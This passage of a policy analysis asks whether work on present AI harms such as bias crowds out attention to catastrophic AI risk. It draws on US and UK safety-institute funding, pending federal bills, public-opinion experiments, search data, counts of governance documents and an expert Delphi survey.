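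The United States also removed fairness, and its AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, did not grow. In March 2025 the government sent the institute's research partners a new agreement that dropped both the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness". That July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework. By then the administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

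Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had set the same limit for the original institute two years earlier. The British institute has about eight times as much funding, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The centre also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. That autumn officials asked its staff to also report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politicians soften the centre's findings,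 while others thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Work on bias after 2025 | Continues elsewhere in government | Removed from federal guidance |
| Money before the change | £100 million to start the institute's predecessor in 2023 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 |
| Money afterwards | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
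| Leadership in 2026 | Interim director | No permanent director since July |
| Reports on AI systems | Still publishes | Stopped by August 2026 |

This comparison is hard to interpret because the administration's general dislike of regulation could explain both the removal of fairness from the guidance document and the neglect of the centre. A government that disliked work on bias but wanted to prepare for catastrophe might have moved people and money from the first to the second. Deleting words from the document also freed almost no people or money to move.

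The two countries made similar cuts and got very different results, so the cuts are unlikely to be the main reason for either. Britain had already decided that the state should test frontier models. In September 2026, the US president asked companies for "tremendous self-policing".

### Congress at the end of 2026

Members of Congress from both parties have shown interest in a stronger centre. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would authorize $20 million a year for the centre, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Roll Call's account of the meeting doesn't mention anyone asking for the money to go to work on bias or consumer protection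 instead.

AI bills cleared committee more easily than they reached a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor. In the same week, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

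By then, consumer groups were also asking for frontier rules. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate warning of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, alongside the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. They wanted safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and no federal ban on stronger state laws.

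The letter calls binding standards for advanced AI the minimum, and mentions further rules on children's chatbots as one of several measures that deserve attention. Common Sense Media therefore signed a letter that put catastrophic risk ahead of its own best-known cause. This is only one letter, and the summer's break-ins had made signing it easier, but the signature is hard to reconcile with the idea that consumer advocates in Washington were holding back rules on frontier AI.

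By early December there were three major proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

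None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The June draft led by Trahan and Obernolte would have, and Obernolte has not joined the revised version. A backlash against Colorado may have endangered the frontier laws in the summer, but by December it had lost influence over the main federal bills.

Congress has passed none of these bills, nor a general law against discrimination by AI. The best-known federal law on a present AI harm, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes. A law that narrow cannot have used up the time Congress needed for frontier models. In the week when two of the three proposals appeared, members held several hearings on another AI subject, questioning Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips that may have reached China, and they plan to hold more.

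The proposals also have little time left to pass. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would start only 18 months later.

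## Do people and documents concerned with present harms neglect catastrophic ones?

An online experiment can test directly whether reading about biased software makes people worry less about catastrophe. But most researchers who have run such experiments were testing the distraction argument, so they measured whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms.

### What headlines do to readers

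Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest test, with 10,800 participants in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would not differ between groups.

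Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjusted p-values allow for the fact that, with so many tests, a few will look significant by chance. A value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance is an unlikely explanation.

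| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
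| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The strongest evidence for the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, but the third study did not reproduce it. In the first study, headlines about catastrophe also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. Hoes said in a University of Zurich news article that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

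None of these figures tests the crowding-out claim, but the experiment's data could. One group read only about immediate harms, and in the third study its members also rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi chart those ratings, but in the text they report effects only for the headlines about catastrophe. Their data are public, so anyone can calculate how reading about immediate harms affected the ratings of existential risks.

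The test would be fairly sensitive. The effect of 0.12 points in the third study had an unadjusted p-value of 0.02, which implies a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 0.05 points. If the reverse effect has a similar standard error, the study would usually detect a real fall of 0.15 points on the five-point scale.

Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms, and AI as less capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, so they were not indifferent to catastrophe and may just have thought it improbable. People who had just read five headlines about existential risk ranked the two in the same order.

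Friedrich tested both directions in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, though only for a four-week course project in 2023. Some students answered questions about AI safety first, and others started with AI bias. Friedrich's summary, *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* ("x-risk" means existential risk), reports that neither order reduced how important students thought the other problem was, their support for policies on it, or their willingness to fund research. The only significant effect was that students who started with AI safety gave more support to policies against bias.

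Thinking about bias did not make these students less worried about AI safety, which counts against the crowding-out claim. But the experiment had only 82 students, 41 in each group, so it would usually fail to detect an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. An effect of that size would make a student with an average level of worry less worried than nearly two thirds of the group. Answering a few questions about bias is also a much weaker influence than years of news about it.

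Friedrich found that students who worried more about one subject tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28. The sample was small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47. Even 0.07 would be hard to explain if people had a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two subjects.

### Which warnings persuade people?

Campaigners want to know which warnings about AI make people act. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

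Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that an AI takeover is too abstract because nobody has experienced anything like it. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Mass death from AI-designed weapons is also a catastrophic risk, so existential risk can't have scored low simply because people refuse to think about catastrophe.

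This ranking does not show crowding out, because respondents had to choose among the messages. Someone who picked a message about jobs could not also pick one about extinction from the same four, even if both were alarming. The scores are relative, so they would stay the same if every message became twice as persuasive. A test of the crowding-out claim would show the messages about jobs to only some people, then ask everyone how much they worried about extinction.

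Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and want governments to deal with catastrophic risks. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they expect this to create public demand for broader rules. As evidence, they point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. If they are right, concern about present harms helps people who fear catastrophe. But a legislature that hears from thousands of worried parents may pass a law on children's chatbots and do nothing more. A message test cannot show whether broader rules would follow.

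Polls offer little support for the crowding-out claim. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of people in various surveys are concerned about losing control of AI. That figure has held steady while concern about job losses and deepfakes has grown in some polls, whereas a fall would have been better evidence for the claim. Its supporters can still say that concern about loss of control would have risen if people had not been worrying about deepfakes, but no poll can test that.

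### Searches, followers and grants

Friedrich's summary refers readers to a 2023 post by Erich Grunewald for evidence on web searches, policy and funding. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, also tested the distraction argument by asking whether the warnings of catastrophe that spring had taken attention away from present harms.

Most of what Grunewald found counts against the claim that attention to existential risk draws attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Prominent critics of present harms kept gaining Twitter followers. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million, more than twice its largest earlier grant to the group. But three of the four round tables on risk at Britain's AI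 Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which is some evidence for the claim.

Grunewald also built a statistical model of Google searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model controls for general interest in AI, since news about ChatGPT could increase all these searches at once. But it assumes that nothing else affects both kinds of search. If a televised hearing had one witness on extinction and another on biased policing software, viewers might look up both, and the model would wrongly attribute the searches about bias to interest in extinction. Grunewald acknowledges that such hidden causes probably exist and calls the evidence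 weak.

After the spring of 2023, searches about existential risk fell back while searches about AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose. This pattern looks more like crowding out than the rest of the data does. But two open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google had made interest in existential risk unusually high, and searches prompted by a burst of news normally fall when the news stops, even if the public hasn't started worrying about something else.

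### Counting risks in laws and policies

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* sorts more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents by the kinds of AI risk they address. The documents, most of them American, come from AGORA, a collection kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A language model rates each document's coverage of 24 types of risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the five risks that appear in the most documents and the five that appear in the fewest.

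| In the most documents | In the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems, and attacks on them | Welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Failures of governance | Risks from AI systems interacting with each other |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

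Concern about present harms does not appear to have pushed out everything else, since discrimination is not in the left-hand column and weapons and dangerous capabilities are not in the right. People who work on present harms typically care about privacy and transparency, but they also care about environmental damage and the devaluation of artists' work, and officials hardly mention those two. Security flaws and unreliable systems matter both to people concerned with present harms and to those concerned with catastrophic ones. The "governance failure" entry is best ignored, because MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* says that the language model did not handle the category well enough.

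Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, looked more closely at 684 American federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. They measured breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that come with clear measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more. Depth was below half for nearly every risk, so federal officials treat most AI risks briefly, whether they are present harms or catastrophic ones.

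These counts have several weaknesses. AGORA includes bills that never passed, and it usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. For example, an employer who rejects Black applicants because of biased software may be breaking discrimination law, but a discrimination law that doesn't mention AI would not be counted. General rules on pathogens or explosives would be missing for the same reason. The classification is also approximate. The pilot project, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT team has found that the model tends to label a document as covering a risk when the document merely uses the language of governance.

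Even a perfect count would not prove displacement. Suppose a government has published 100 documents on AI. Forty are about discrimination and come from the housing and employment departments, and five are about AI-designed weapons and come from the security ministry. If the housing and employment departments had never taken an interest in AI, there would be 60 documents, and the share about weapons would rise from 5 per cent to more than 8 per cent. But there would still be only five documents about weapons, and the country would be no better prepared for an attack. Work on discrimination displaced work on weapons only if some of the people who wrote the 40 documents would otherwise have worked on weapons.

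A share also gives every document equal weight. One of the five might be a law that requires developers to test their models, while most of the 40 might be speeches and strategy papers that each contain one sentence on fairness.

### What do experts want governments to work on?

A low share for catastrophic risk looks like neglect only if catastrophic risk deserves a higher share. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about the same 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers.

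The experts didn't agree on what mattered most. When each chose the three risks that worried them most over the next five years, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. Concentration of power followed with 23.5 per cent, disinformation with 22.1 per cent, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality with 21.6 per cent each. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5 per cent of the lists, so even the most common choice appeared only about twice as often as it would have by chance.

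The experts' ratings of severity were just as close. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each averaged 3.49 out of 5, with concentration of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. False information is a present harm, but the experts gave it a 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, compared with 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

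This study defines "catastrophe" broadly to include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. A regulator therefore can't rely on the study's percentages alone to decide how much of the budget should go to preventing mass death.

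The panel was also not a random sample of people who understand AI. Experts on AI risk may take up the subject because they are already worried, while most AI researchers work on other subjects. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, Karanam reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not".

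A government that followed the Delphi panel's advice would probably still spread its effort widely. It would certainly work on dangerous capabilities, since the experts thought cost-effective measures could cut the chance that these cause a catastrophe to about 12 per cent. But it would also work on disinformation and concentration of power. The panel's answers suggest that this spread would reflect disagreement among informed people about what comes first, though a critic who saw only the staff list might conclude that the other work had pushed out work on dangerous capabilities.

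Hung and colleagues compare the federal documents with this panel's ratings of how vulnerable each sector of the economy is. They convert each rating from a 1 to 5 scale to a 0 to 1 scale, then subtract the share of documents on a risk that mention the sector. For example, if experts rate hospitals at 4 for some risk, which converts to 0.75, and 20 per cent of the documents on that risk mention hospitals, the gap is 0.55. Documents seldom mention most sectors, so almost every sector has a gap, and only the ranking of the gaps is very informative.

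Relative to how vulnerable the experts think they are, finance and healthcare get little attention in the documents, while public administration and national security get a lot. This does not fit the usual picture of a government absorbed by consumer harms. Work on present harms is supposed to protect people like the patient wrongly sent home by a hospital's software or the borrower wrongly rejected by a bank's. National security, by contrast, is one of the sectors the panel considered most exposed to weapons and cyberattacks. But the documents may mention it for other reasons, such as the army's own use of AI, so a high count of mentions does not show that the government is preparing for catastrophe.

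### From opinions to institutions

People can worry about both present and catastrophic harms, as Friedrich's students apparently did, but an institution has to decide whom to hire. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but confines the organisation's own work to the present and near future. It objects to superintelligence getting "outsized attention" when highly capable models already need urgent regulation. A survey of AlgorithmWatch's staff might find plenty of concern about powerful models, although nobody there works on runaway AI. Such specialisation is ordinary for a small non-profit and becomes a problem only if every organisation with money and legal powers specialises in the same thing.

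Policies can also conflict when the concerns behind them do not. In a reply to Friedrich's summary, a reader pointed out that many people who fear catastrophe want only a few companies to build advanced AI, because this would make a race between them less likely. But fewer companies would also mean more concentrated power, which is a present harm. The reader added that a government convinced of the danger might restrict civil liberties in ways that nobody would otherwise accept. Friedrich thought competition law and tax reform could deal with the concentration of power. That may be right, but it would require more laws, which a legislature may not have time to pass.

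Politicians may also respond to different arguments than voters do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support AI safety measures, but it advises against starting with extinction when talking to the public. If officials and legislators decide most AI policy themselves, experiments on ordinary readers are weak evidence of what governments will do.

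Public opinion does not usually seem to determine AI policy. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and found that the public ranks AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. They cite research showing that when voters do not consider an issue pressing, elites and institutions have more influence over policy than the public does. Even if headlines about biased software made readers slightly less worried about catastrophe, the AI Office would not necessarily lose any of the roughly 40 people in its safety unit. A minister could also respond to a scandal over hiring software by moving the next ten posts to the employment department, even if the public's fears had not changed.
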